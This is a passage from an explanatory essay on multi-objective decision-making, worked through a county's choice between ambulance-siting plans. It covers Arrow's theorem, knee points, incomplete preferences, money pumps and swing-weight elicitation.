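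Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argued that the theorem applies only indirectly. According to Gaertner, one of their reasons was that nearly all engineering criteria require as much of something as possible, as little as possible, or an amount close to a target, so condition 1 is stronger than engineers need.

Gaertner replies with four designs of increasing power, *a* to *d*. Their order is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* by weight; *c*, *b*, *d*, *a* by power-to-weight ratio; and *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* by cost. Each ranking is sensible, but *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*, each on two of the three criteria. Choosing by the majority of criteria therefore produces a cycle.

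The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper objection, raised by the philosopher Susan Hurley. Unlike a person, who can change their mind, a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. D reaches 90% of rural residents, so on this view a rule shouldn't have to handle an imaginary D that reaches 55%. This is a good objection if the county wants a rule for one decision. It is much weaker for a general-purpose formula, since the next county will have different plans with different scores.

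Some analysts prefer to give up condition 5. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. It cannot choose among the county's four surviving plans, because on a two-objective frontier without ties, one ranking is always the reverse of the other, so every plan gets the same total. If the planners leave the dominated plan E on the list, C wins with 7 points against 6 each for A, B and D.

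Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that a popular chart for comparing designs in pairs gives the same results as the Borda count. They accept that giving up Arrow's condition 5 is devastating in theory, but doubt it does as much harm in practice. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Engineering Design* adds that engineers often confuse this condition with another, associated with Amartya Sen. Arrow's condition holds the list of options fixed and changes how the objectives rank them, while Sen's concerns what happens to a choice when the list changes. The paper argues that breaking Arrow's condition isn't automatically irrational. Even if that is right, a county that chooses C only because E is on the list would struggle to explain its choice.

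The other solution is to use more information than rankings contain. For people, Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between people. The county's planners have the same problem. They know that B saves 20 more lives than C but reaches a share of rural residents that is 10 percentage points lower. Both scales are sound, but to weigh the gain against the loss, the planners must decide how many percentage points of rural coverage a life is worth, which is the trade-off rate that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

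Using grades such as "good" and "poor" can also avoid the theorem's conclusion. If every option is graded on an odd number of objectives, ranking the options by their middle grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. But the grades must mean the same thing for every objective, so whoever decides that 70 lives and 60% coverage both count as "good" has already compared lives with coverage.

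Gaertner traces a similar debate in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn held that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories, because scientists who share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity may still weigh them differently. Samir Okasha later applied Arrow's theorem to the same problem, and remarked that Kuhn had found too many acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's theorem leaves none. The county faces both problems, because value functions can justify any of 24 orders and no rule restricted to rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

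### What knee points are good for

Automatic rules can still be useful. Switching from B to A would save one more life but give up three points of rural coverage, while switching from B to C would gain one point but save two fewer lives. Under a weighted sum, B is the best plan for anyone who values a life at between 0.8 and 3 percentage points. Planners who can't agree on an exact rate may well agree on a range that wide, which is enough to choose B. But people who think a life is worth more than three points, which is not an unusual view, will still want A.

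*Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) argues that because comparing a large set of options is hard, an algorithm should pick out a few knee points for the decision-maker to choose from. It also notes that some existing methods can find only one knee, and that some work only with two objectives.

*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines the knee by what a decision-maker could gain by leaving each option, rather than by the line between the extremes. For every possible switch, it divides the gain on one objective by the loss on another, and the knee is the option whose largest ratio is smallest. On the county's rescaled scores, the largest ratio is 0.69 for B, 1.46 for D, 2.33 for C and 2.57 for A, so B is the knee under this definition too.

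If A is dropped, the definitions no longer agree on the knee. B and D tie by the ratios. Both are on the line used to measure distance, and C is on the wrong side of it, in the dent. The distance formula in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* ignores which side of the line a point is on. That doesn't matter on a frontier without dents, but applied literally here, the formula would give C as the knee because C is farthest from the line.

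Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp point out that systems that must act in real time often can't wait for a person to choose a point. Such systems, which include a heating, ventilation and air conditioning controller with three objectives to minimise, need a formula instead. Their paper shows that a standard formula can give very poor results.

With three objectives, the knee is usually defined as the point farthest from the plane through the three individual minima, which are the solutions that are each best on one objective. In the heating problem, these minima lie on very flat or steep stretches of the frontier, and the plane through them is tilted. Finding the farthest point then means minimising a weighted sum with weights of −0.024, 0.967 and −0.009. Because two weights are negative, the sum falls as those two objectives get worse, and the resulting "knee" is a dominated point. Replacing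 the negative weights with zero doesn't help, because that minimises one objective and ignores the other two.

The remedy is to cut off those stretches first, which moves the reference points. The analyst excludes any solution where giving up one unit on one objective could gain more than *L* units on another. The best remaining solution on each objective is called a "non-extreme individual minimum". Finding these points takes at most two weighted-sum calculations per objective, including those for rescaling. In the heating problem, with *L* just under 20, the new weights were all positive and gave a balanced compromise. Only 186 of the 1,520 frontier points the researchers computed lay within the box set by the new reference points, so searching only that box could have skipped more than 87% of the work. The researchers leave the effect on a running controller to future research.

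A limit near 20 is loose, and few people would miss the options it removes. It would remove none of the county's options, but a limit of 2 on the rescaled scores would remove A and C.

### Shortening the list instead

A less ambitious use of formulas is to shorten the frontier and let a person choose from what remains. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, studied three ways to select a "slate" of a given size:

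- *Uniformity* makes the two most similar options on the slate as different as possible.
- *Coverage* (which has nothing to do with ambulances here) makes sure that no omitted option is far from the nearest one on the slate.
- *Directed coverage*, their own proposal, is similar but counts only the objectives on which the omitted option does better, because only those are a loss to the decision-maker.

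All three measure distance by adding up the differences on each objective, so they need comparable scales too. For a slate of three plans on the county's rescaled scores, uniformity picks A, C and D, which leaves out B, the plan that most of the one-point rules recommend. Directed coverage picks A, B and D. Coverage rates the two slates equally.

Boehmer and Wittmann tested the measures against five axioms:

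| Axiom | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selected option that improves stays on the slate | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting an option into two near-copies doesn't change the slate | Yes | No | No |
| A selected option with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays if that score becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
| An option with a clear overall lead over every other is selected | No | No | Yes |
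| An option very far from all the others is selected | No | Yes | No |

The most surprising result, in the top row, is that improving a plan can get it removed from the slate under uniformity or coverage, because the improvement may bring it closer to other plans. But no measure satisfies more than two of the five axioms, and Boehmer and Wittmann regard the last three as matters of taste. They haven't shown that satisfying all five is impossible, and they list impossibility results as future work.

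They also compared the measures on 19 frontiers, 13 from standard test problems and six from simulated agents performing a simple task. Each slate contained 5%, 10% or 25% of the options. Slates chosen for uniformity or coverage were typically more than 50% worse on directed coverage than the best slate. The reverse gap could be larger. On the simulated agents' frontiers, with a quarter of the options kept, slates chosen for directed coverage scored nearly five times as badly on coverage as the best ones. The average sum of the objectives varied much less, and every method came within 7% of the best on average. (That yardstick is itself an equal-weights formula.)

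Finding the best slate is fast with two objectives. Boehmer and Wittmann proved that it is NP-hard for all three measures when there are three or more objectives, so no known method is fast on every large problem. For their experiments, they cut the largest frontiers down to 200 randomly chosen options, removing some options before applying any of the measures.

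## Equal, unknown or incomparable options

A council that distrusts every automatic formula has to compare the plans itself, and it may not be able to tell whether B or D is better. This can happen for several reasons, and each calls for a different next step. In the hardest case, no ranking of the two plans is correct, though philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist.

A choice between two plans can be easy even when neither dominates the other. The imaginary plan that saves nobody and reaches 91% of rural residents is on the frontier alongside D, which saves 40 lives and reaches 90%, but hardly anyone would hesitate between them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper mainly about whether AI agents can recognise hard choices, gives the starker example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Wang points out that incomparability is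 a relation between options, not between objectives. Every comparison the county makes involves both lives and rural coverage, which are different kinds of thing, but many of those comparisons are still easy.

### Four reasons for not ranking B and D

The council may think the plans are equally good. If it values one life a year at exactly 0.8 percentage points of coverage, B and D both total 122 points, and it has no reason to favour either.

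The council may instead be unsure of the facts, since the scores are only forecasts. If the council values a life at one point, D totals 130, and B beats that only if it saves more than 80 lives. If the forecast of 90 lives for B could be wrong by 20 in either direction, the council can't know which plan would turn out better, though better data would help.

Or the councillors may never have asked themselves how much coverage a life is worth, in which case they need time to think. Even so, they may already have a preference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this view, a councillor who would reliably favour B after an hour's thought already prefers B, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every possible sum.

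Finally, the council may know the facts and have thought hard about the trade-off, and still think that neither plan is better and that they are not equally good. Its preference is then **incomplete**. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes people in this position as preferring each option in some respects, but having no settled rate for trading those respects against each other.

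### The small-improvement test

To test whether the council regards B and D as equal, suppose the planners find a way to save one more life under B, which changes its result to (91, 50). If B and D were equally good, the improved B would have to be better than D. At 0.8 points per life, for example, it totals 122.8 against D's 122. So if the council still ranks neither plan above the other, it didn't regard the original B and D as equal.

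According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a version of this argument appeared in print in 1958, when R. Duncan Luce attributed it to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it better than the musical one.

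A large enough improvement can still make one option better than the other. Suppose the councillors agree only that saving a life is worth between 0.4 and 5 percentage points of coverage. A plan with 50% coverage is then better than D at every agreed rate if it saves more than 140 lives, and worse at every agreed rate if it saves fewer than 48. If it saves a number in between, the council can't rank it against D.

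The test assumes that anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and with two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. This person is indifferent between two lumps and either of the other amounts. A council whose indifference worked the same way could call D equal to both versions of B. But the example relies on differences too small to notice, and a difference of one life a year is noticeable.

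A bigger limitation is that the test rules out only equality. One more life won't sway a council that is unsure whether B would save 70 lives or 110, and it may not sway one that hasn't thought about the trade-off. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) raises the related objection that the test can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague.

### Rival explanations

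Suppose the council has good data and has deliberated for months, but still fails to rank B and D. Philosophers have offered at least five accounts of why this happens.

Raz holds that the options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He doesn't think this makes choosing unreasonable, because there are good reasons for B and good reasons for D.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument can be adapted to the county. If D's rural coverage were reduced one point at a time to 49%, B would dominate it, so the two would certainly be comparable. Chang holds that a small change on one dimension can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones. If she is right, B and the original D are comparable too, although neither is better and they are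 not equal.

The weak point in Chang's argument is its long chain of small steps. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but it is a mistake to conclude that a heap will remain however many grains are removed. Critics have asked whether the argument makes the same mistake.

John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that B is better than D. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but that argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. His explanation doesn't depend on that argument, and it uses only vagueness, which everyone already accepts.

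Chang replies that an arbitrary ruling can settle a vague case but not a hard choice. If a barbers' association declares that anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs is bald, there is nothing left to find out. If the council declares that a life is worth two points, B comes out ahead of D, but residents can still sensibly ask whether B is better. This is a good reply, but it depends on the feeling that a real question remains, which a defender of vagueness may say is misleading.

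Others think there is a right answer that nobody knows. Wang rejects this view, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The choice would still be hard even if he could predict exactly what each option would achieve, so uncertainty about outcomes isn't the whole problem. There could still be a correct trade-off rate that the student can't discover, although it is difficult to say what would make a particular rate correct.

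Wlodek Rabinowicz defines "better" and "on a par" in terms of permissible preferences. B is better than D if everyone is rationally required to prefer B. The two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, so two councillors could disagree without either making a mistake.

Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek later used sets of permissible rankings to define degrees of commensurability, so that one option can be almost better than another. This refinement is appealing, but the measured degree can depend on how the rates are expressed. B beats D at every rate above 0.8 points per life, which is 91% of the range from 0.4 to 5. If the council expresses the same rates as lives per point, they run from 0.2 to 2.5, and B beats D in only 46% of that range.

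One account needn't explain every hard case. In *How It All Relates*, Andersson (2017) argues that in some hard cases one option is determinately better or the two are equal, that in others it is vague which of these relations holds, and that none involves parity or incomparability.

### Two rules for a range of weights

The council can narrow the list without deciding which account is right. It needs only a set of trade-off rates that it regards as permissible, such as the range from 0.4 to 5 points per life. The totals at four of those rates are:

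| Plan | 0.4 points per life | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 | 220 | 520 |
| B | 86 | 140 | 230 | 500 |
| C | 88 | 130 | 200 | 410 |
| D | 106 | 130 | 170 | 290 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is to choose an option that is best under at least one permissible weighting. D is best at rates below 0.8, B between 0.8 and 3, and A above 3, so the rule allows all three but excludes C, which is never best.

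The economist Amartya Sen's rule is to choose an option that no other beats under every permissible weighting. A, B and D pass this test too, and so does C. B beats C at most rates but not at 0.4, A only above 1.33, and D only below 1. E fails both tests because C dominates it.

The case for Levi's rule is that a council choosing C couldn't name any rate in its range at which C is the best plan. Councillors with different rates would disagree about what to build instead, but they would all agree that something else was better. Sen's rule is less demanding, and a council that chose C could defend it against any particular alternative by naming a permissible rate at which C is the better of the two.

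C's status could easily change under either rule. If the council decides that a life is worth at least 0.6 points, B beats C throughout the range, and C fails Sen's test. C also fails if the council can draw lots and judges lotteries by their averages, because the 60:40 lottery between B and D then dominates it. Levi's rule excludes C only because the council has limited itself to weighted sums, and some other value functions rank C first.

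### The money pump

Standard decision theory assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, theorists have often assumed this for mathematical convenience, without arguing that rationality requires it. The best-known argument that it does is the money pump argument, which holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

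Suppose the council has adopted B. An official proposes switching to D. The council doesn't prefer B to D, so it agrees. The official later proposes switching from D to a slightly worse version of B, with the result (89, 50). The council has no preference between those two either, so it agrees again. It now has a plan that saves one fewer life than B and reaches the same share of rural residents.

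But the council didn't have to agree to either switch. It can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has given up. After giving up B, it would therefore refuse (89, 50).

Broome defends a similar view, that choosing D over B is also a decision to choose D over anything worse than B. The council can change its mind, as long as it repudiates the earlier decision. It goes wrong only if it endorses both decisions at once. Chang adds that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason to stay with it.

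Gustafsson has a stronger version, in which a cautious agent has to accept a loss. The council starts with B and receives up to four offers in turn. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four leaves it with B:

1. A plan with the result (89, 50).
2. A plan with the result (88, 50).
3. D, with the result (40, 90).
4. A plan with the result (39, 90).

The council reasons backwards from offer 4, where it might accept (39, 90) or keep B, since it prefers neither. At offer 3, refusing D could leave it with (39, 90), which is worse than D, but not with anything it prefers to D. Gustafsson argues that it must therefore accept D. Offer 2 then amounts to a choice between (88, 50) and D, and the council could choose either. So at offer 1, refusing (89, 50) could leave it with (88, 50), which is worse, but not with anything it prefers. By the same argument, it must accept (89, 50), even though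 it could have kept B by refusing every offer.

The argument relies on ten listed assumptions in addition to the council's preferences. The precautionary reasoning is easy to doubt, because the council controls what it does at offer 4 and can decide now to keep B. Gustafsson also assumes "decision-tree separability", the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead. This rules out the policy of remembering what one gave up, so anyone who finds that policy sensible has a reason to reject the principle. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

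Remembering the past is not quite enough, though. Suppose the council could switch from B to D and then from D to (91, 50). If it refuses the first switch, it never accepts anything worse than what it gave up, but it misses the chance to save another life. The LessWrong discussion *Why not subagents* considers such a policy, the Caprice Rule, and accepts that an agent following it must also look ahead. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing between whole plans, designed to stop an agent from accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

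So the money pump gives the council a reason to keep minutes and read them before the next vote, but only a weak reason to invent a precise trade-off rate.

### Taking the sugar

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when chance is involved. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone whose lack of preference survives small improvements to either option. In a version for the county, the council must sign one of two contracts, and a fair coin then determines which plan it gets:

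| Contract | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | (91, 50) | (41, 90) |
| Plain | (40, 90) | (90, 50) |

The plain contract gives an even chance of B or D. The sweetened one gives an even chance of the same two plans with one more life saved in each, so it seems obviously better. But if the coin lands heads, the sweetened contract gives (91, 50) and the plain one gives D, and the council won't prefer (91, 50) to D. If it lands tails, the sweetened contract gives (41, 90) and the plain one gives B, and the council won't prefer (41, 90) to B. The council knows before the toss that it won't prefer the sweetened contract's result to the plain one's, so it's unclear why it should have to choose the sweetened contract.

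Doody shows that no theory that allows incomplete preferences can satisfy all four of these principles:

1. If two gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, be indifferent between them.
2. If one gamble gives an outcome you prefer however chance turns out, prefer that gamble.
3. If you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, prefer X to Z.
4. If you know you won't prefer the outcome of one gamble to the outcome of another, you don't have to prefer the first gamble.

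A third contract could give B on heads and D on tails. By principle 1, the council should be indifferent between this contract and the plain one. By principle 2, it should prefer the sweetened contract to the third, so by principle 3 it must also prefer the sweetened contract to the plain one. But by principle 4, the council doesn't have to prefer the sweetened contract to the plain one.

Most of the dispute is about principles 1 and 4. Hare favours the sweetened contract, and so does Bader in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Doody counts Levi's and Sen's approaches as supporting it too. Both compare gambles by expected value under each permissible weighting, and the sweetened contract saves one more life on average whatever the weights. Miriam Schoenfield and others defend versions of principle 4, arguing that rationality shouldn't require more than getting the outcomes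 one actually prefers.

One argument for principle 4 is that the council may defer to its better-informed future self, which will have no preference once the coin has landed. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that this argument would justify too much. Someone offered a bet on heads and a bet on tails knows that, with full information, they would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet.

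They also argue that people should look at the considerations behind their preferences. Rural coverage is 40 points lower under the sweetened contract than under the plain one on heads, and 40 points higher on tails, so the differences cancel out. The sweetened contract saves 51 more lives on heads and 49 fewer on tails, so it does better on lives saved overall.

Their other argument starts with a plan that is worse than B and D on both objectives, such as (30, 45). The council presumably doesn't care which side of a coin brings B and which brings the bad plan, and likewise for D and the bad plan. Francis and Gustafsson derive from this that it shouldn't care which side brings B and which brings D. The derivation needs only transitivity and the principle that one can ignore cases in which two gambles have the same result.

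This is a strong case for the sweetened contract. The council can accept it and still have no preference between B and D, because it does not have to compare 50 lives with 40 points of coverage.

### Making the choice

With three or four plans still on the list, the council could pick one arbitrarily. Wang thinks this is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but that it often seems unfitting in a case like Sartre's student's. Siting ambulances is closer to the student's case. Picking arbitrarily also leaves room for bias, since an arbitrary choice of A looks the same as a choice made because the council's chair lives in the town.

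Drawing lots removes that suspicion and gives each plan a known chance. But the council still has to decide which plans to include and with what probabilities. If the plans that pass Levi's test get equal chances, the council has a two-thirds chance of drawing one that saves at least 90 lives. If it uses Sen's test instead, which also admits C, the chance falls to a half.

The council could also keep deliberating until it forms a preference. Wang and Chang agree that people can do this without learning new facts. Chang thinks that when existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create new ones by committing to an option. This idea is attractive for someone choosing a career, who is partly deciding what kind of person to be. It is harder to apply to a council whose members might commit to different plans. If Rabinowicz is right, two councillors can both reason well and end up with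 opposite preferences, and a vote between them won't show that the loser was mistaken.

Finally, the council could refer the matter to someone else. If the facts are uncertain, it should ask whoever can improve the forecasts, such as the medical director or a statistician. If there is a correct trade-off rate that the councillors don't know, someone with better judgement might help. But if no ranking of B and D is correct, the medical director can't know the answer any better than the council. Asking the director to choose then means letting the director's preference decide, and medical training doesn't settle whether that is legitimate.

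## What a weight means and how to elicit it

To choose between the county's plans, the council or the medical director has to turn a view about lives and rural coverage into a ranking. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options that serve several objectives, usually does this with weights. A weight is a comparison between two specific improvements, such as 60 more lives a year and 70 more percentage points of coverage. People tend to read it as the importance of an objective, but someone who sets a weight without those improvements in mind can end up with the wrong plan.

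### Adding up values

A 2014 talk for INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes the **additive value function** as the most common model in the field:

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ(*x*)

Each *v*ᵢ converts the option's score on objective *i* into a value from 0 for the worst level in a stated range to 1 for the best. The weights add up to 1.

The *v*ᵢ can be curves, so this isn't necessarily a weighted sum of the scores themselves. If the first few points of rural coverage matter most, the curve for coverage rises steeply and then flattens. Analysts often find the curve by bisection. They ask the decision-maker for the level that splits the range into two equally valuable parts, then split each part the same way. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) defines two improvements as equally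 valuable if the decision-maker would give up the same amount of another objective for either.

A curved value scale can rank plan C first, although no weighted sum of the raw scores does. Suppose the council thinks that raising coverage from 20% to 50% brings 70% of the benefit of raising it to 90%, and that raising it to 60% brings 90% of that benefit. If lives stay on a straight scale with a weight of 2/7 and coverage gets 5/7, C scores 0.79, B 0.74, D 0.71 and A 0.29. C comes first because the curve assigns more value than a straight scale would to the increase in coverage from B to C, and less to the increase from C to D.

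Finding curves takes time, so *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) uses bisection only for each stakeholder's most important objectives and recommends thorough sensitivity analysis to make up for the shortcut. The examples below use linear scales.

### When adding is legitimate

An additive function can represent a person's preferences only if the objectives contribute independently. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard condition, **preferential independence**, in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A group of objectives is preferentially independent of the others if the person's ranking of options that differ only on that group doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. If there are at least three objectives and every group meets this condition, an additive function can reproduce the person's ranking, given some technical assumptions.

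Someone who prefers red wine to white with beef, but white to red with fish, violates the condition. For this person, the value of the wine depends on the dish, so the two can't be valued separately and added together.

The county could run into the same problem with a third objective, the share of villages that have a trained volunteer who can treat patients before the ambulance arrives. With no volunteers anywhere, the council might prefer C to B, giving up 20 lives a year to reach another 10% of rural residents. With a volunteer in every village, a slow ambulance does less harm, and the council might prefer B. No additive function can produce this reversal, because both plans have the same share of villages with volunteers in each comparison, so the volunteers add the same amount to both totals and can't change which is higher. The usual remedy is to redefine the objectives, for example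 by counting the rural residents whom anyone with training can reach within 30 minutes.

Sun and colleagues describe a direct test for this. Once someone is indifferent between two options, the analyst changes a third objective from its worst level to its best in both options and asks whether the person is still indifferent.

With only two objectives, preferential independence requires little more than that more of each is always better. The county therefore needs a stronger condition, *difference independence*, which means that the value of a change in one objective doesn't depend on the level of the other. Food and water don't meet this condition for someone who needs both to survive. Lives and coverage seem to meet it, since there is no obvious reason why going from 50% to 60% coverage would matter more in a county that saves 70 lives a year than in one that saves 90.

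*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide, gives a useful warning sign: a stakeholder trying to score options on one criterion says "it depends on" another. But the guide describes the requirement as the absence of a causal link between scores, which is a different condition. Reaching rural patients sooner saves some of their lives, so coverage affects lives saved, yet the council can still add the two values.

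The causal link creates a risk of double counting. If the council wants rural coverage only because it saves lives, those lives are already in the first column, so coverage should get no weight and A wins. To give coverage any weight, the council needs another reason to want it, such as relieving pain or treating the countryside fairly.

### "How important is safety?"

Most councillors would probably say that saving lives is more important than rural coverage, but they might still refuse to cut coverage from 90% to 20% to save one more life a year. Knowing which goal they think is more important is therefore not enough to decide whether to build A or D.

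The UK guide illustrates the problem with the example of a family buying a car. Asked in the abstract, the family would give safety a large weight. But if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety hardly helps to choose between them and should get a small weight. The family cares about safety as much as before, but the weight applies to the small difference between the safest and the least safe car on the list.

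A weight is therefore a scaling constant. It converts a 0-to-1 scale for one objective into the common currency of the total, and if the ends of the scale move, the weight has to move too. (Weights in the analytic hierarchy process have a different meaning.)

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, describe weights in the same way, as scaling constants anchored in the decision-maker's trade-offs. For military simulations with too many cases for a person to judge, they propose calculating weights from how much the results vary instead. In their example, casualties get less weight if they are high in every scenario.

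This captures only half of the car example. The data can show how far an objective varies, but someone still has to judge how much that variation matters. Akay and colleagues accept that their weights don't measure subjective importance. They assume that the decision-maker has already approved scales whose ranges reflect the importance of each attribute, so the decision-maker makes that judgement when approving the scales.

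### Swing weighting in the county

A **swing weight** expresses the worth of moving an objective from the worst to the best level in a stated range. For the county's four non-dominated plans, the procedure goes as follows:

1. State the ranges. Lives run from 40 to 100 a year and coverage from 20% to 90%.
2. Imagine a plan with the worst level of both, (40, 20), and ask which objective the decision-maker would raise to its best level first. This is a choice between (100, 20) and (40, 90), which happen to be A and D. The decision-maker picks lives, so the lives swing gets 100 points.
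3. Ask how much the coverage swing is worth by comparison. The decision-maker says 60% as much, so it gets 60 points.
4. Divide by the total of 160. The weights are 0.625 for lives and 0.375 for coverage.
5. Multiply each plan's values by the weights and add.

| Plan | Value for lives | Value for coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
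| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.375 |

B wins. Steps 2 and 3 contain the judgement about the trade-off, and the last two steps are arithmetic.

The weights would mean little to a resident of the valley, but they are easy to translate into a trade-off between coverage and lives. The coverage swing is worth 60% of the lives swing, so 70 points of coverage are worth 36 lives, or about 1.9 points per life. The council would therefore accept one more death a year to bring another 2% of rural residents within reach, but not to bring in only another 1%.

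That sentence is uncomfortable to say at a public meeting, and the discomfort is a reason to say it. As before, B is the best option if a life is worth between 0.8 and 3 points, A if it is worth more, and D if it is worth less. Councillors who disagree about "the importance of rural services" can argue about this one number instead, and residents can see what each councillor is prepared to give up. For the same reason, published weights, such as those used to rank patients for donor lungs in the United States, need to be shown with their ranges.

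### Checking the answer

The number 60 came from asking for a ratio, which many people find odd to give. In the trade-off method, also called the indifference method, people compare plans instead. For example, how many lives would a plan with only 20% coverage have to save to be exactly as good as D, which saves 40 lives and covers 90%?

If the decision-maker says 76, the two methods agree, because the extra 36 lives are 60% of the lives swing. An answer of 85 would imply that the coverage swing is worth 45 lives, or 75% of the lives swing, and that one life is worth about 1.6 points. The decision-maker would then have to reconsider one of the two answers. In general, if raising the first objective from its worst level to *x* is worth as much as the full swing on the second, then *w*₂ = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*).

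But the discrepancy may not affect the choice. Sensitivity analysis can check this by changing the inputs to see when the winner changes. B wins whenever the coverage swing is worth between 39% and 146% of the lives swing, so it wins at both 60% and 75%. Councillors whose figures ranged from 40% to 140% could all vote for B without agreeing on a figure.

The forecasts leave much less room for error. At 1.9 points per life, B has to save at least 85 lives a year to beat A, and the forecast is 90. The council would do better to spend another month checking that forecast than refining its weights, and the medical director has the expertise it needs for that check.

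The UK guide has an example in which a small change in the weights switches the winner, but the switch depends on what looks like a copying error in a score. Options A and C (unrelated to the ambulance plans) first total 85 and 78.5. The analyst then raises the weight on the second criterion from 50% to 60%, taking five percentage points each from the first and fourth, and C wins by 83 to 82.5. C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the guide's table of agreed scores and 80 in the two tables after it. With 40 throughout, C totals 68.5 and then 75, and A wins both times.

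### How people get weights wrong

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 important mistakes that people often make. The INCOSE talk lists three mistakes in evaluating designs that can lead engineers to select poor ones: using value functions without a common scale, not using swing weights, and leaving out sensitivity analysis. Experiments show that people make mistakes even when they follow a sound procedure.

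One mistake is to adjust weights too little for an attribute's range. In theory, the greater the range, the greater the weight has to be. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights by less than the theory requires. This happened with both methods they tested, though the bias was smaller when they estimated weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Weights based on an intuitive range turned out no better than the others, which counts against the idea that people have some natural range in mind and give good weights for that one.

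Suppose an analyst in the county example stretches the scale for lives to run from 0 to 150, to leave room for future plans. The coverage swing is still worth 36 lives, which is now 24% of the lives swing, so the ranking stays the same if the council answers 24. But if the council still answers 60, D ranks first, with a score of 0.542 to B's 0.536. The implied worth of a life then falls from 1.9 points to 0.8, even though the council's views haven't changed.

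In principle, swing weighting avoids equal weighting's dependence on the list of options, because the decision-maker reassesses the weights when the ranges change. If people adjust the weights too little, some of that dependence remains.

Another mistake is to give an objective more weight because someone has described it in more detail. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. According to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), 256 graduate business students in Aachen took part, evaluating future jobs. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that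 derived weights from judgements of whole options.

One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they are shown and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* tested this on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes once as a flat list and once in a hierarchy, and the results fitted the explanation. The effect isn't universal, since splitting attributes sometimes raised a weight and sometimes lowered it in the experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001).

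A modest splitting bias could change the county's decision. Suppose the planners split lives saved into cardiac arrests and road accidents, with half the swing in each. Each half should get 50 points, and coverage 60. If the council gives each half 80, coverage counts for only 37.5% as much as lives, and A wins. Splitting coverage in two is less risky here, since B would still win if each half got the full 60 points.

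The council could prevent this particular shift by weighing lives against coverage first and then dividing the weight for lives. But if people start from an equal division at every level of a hierarchy, how the planners group the objectives still affects the answer.

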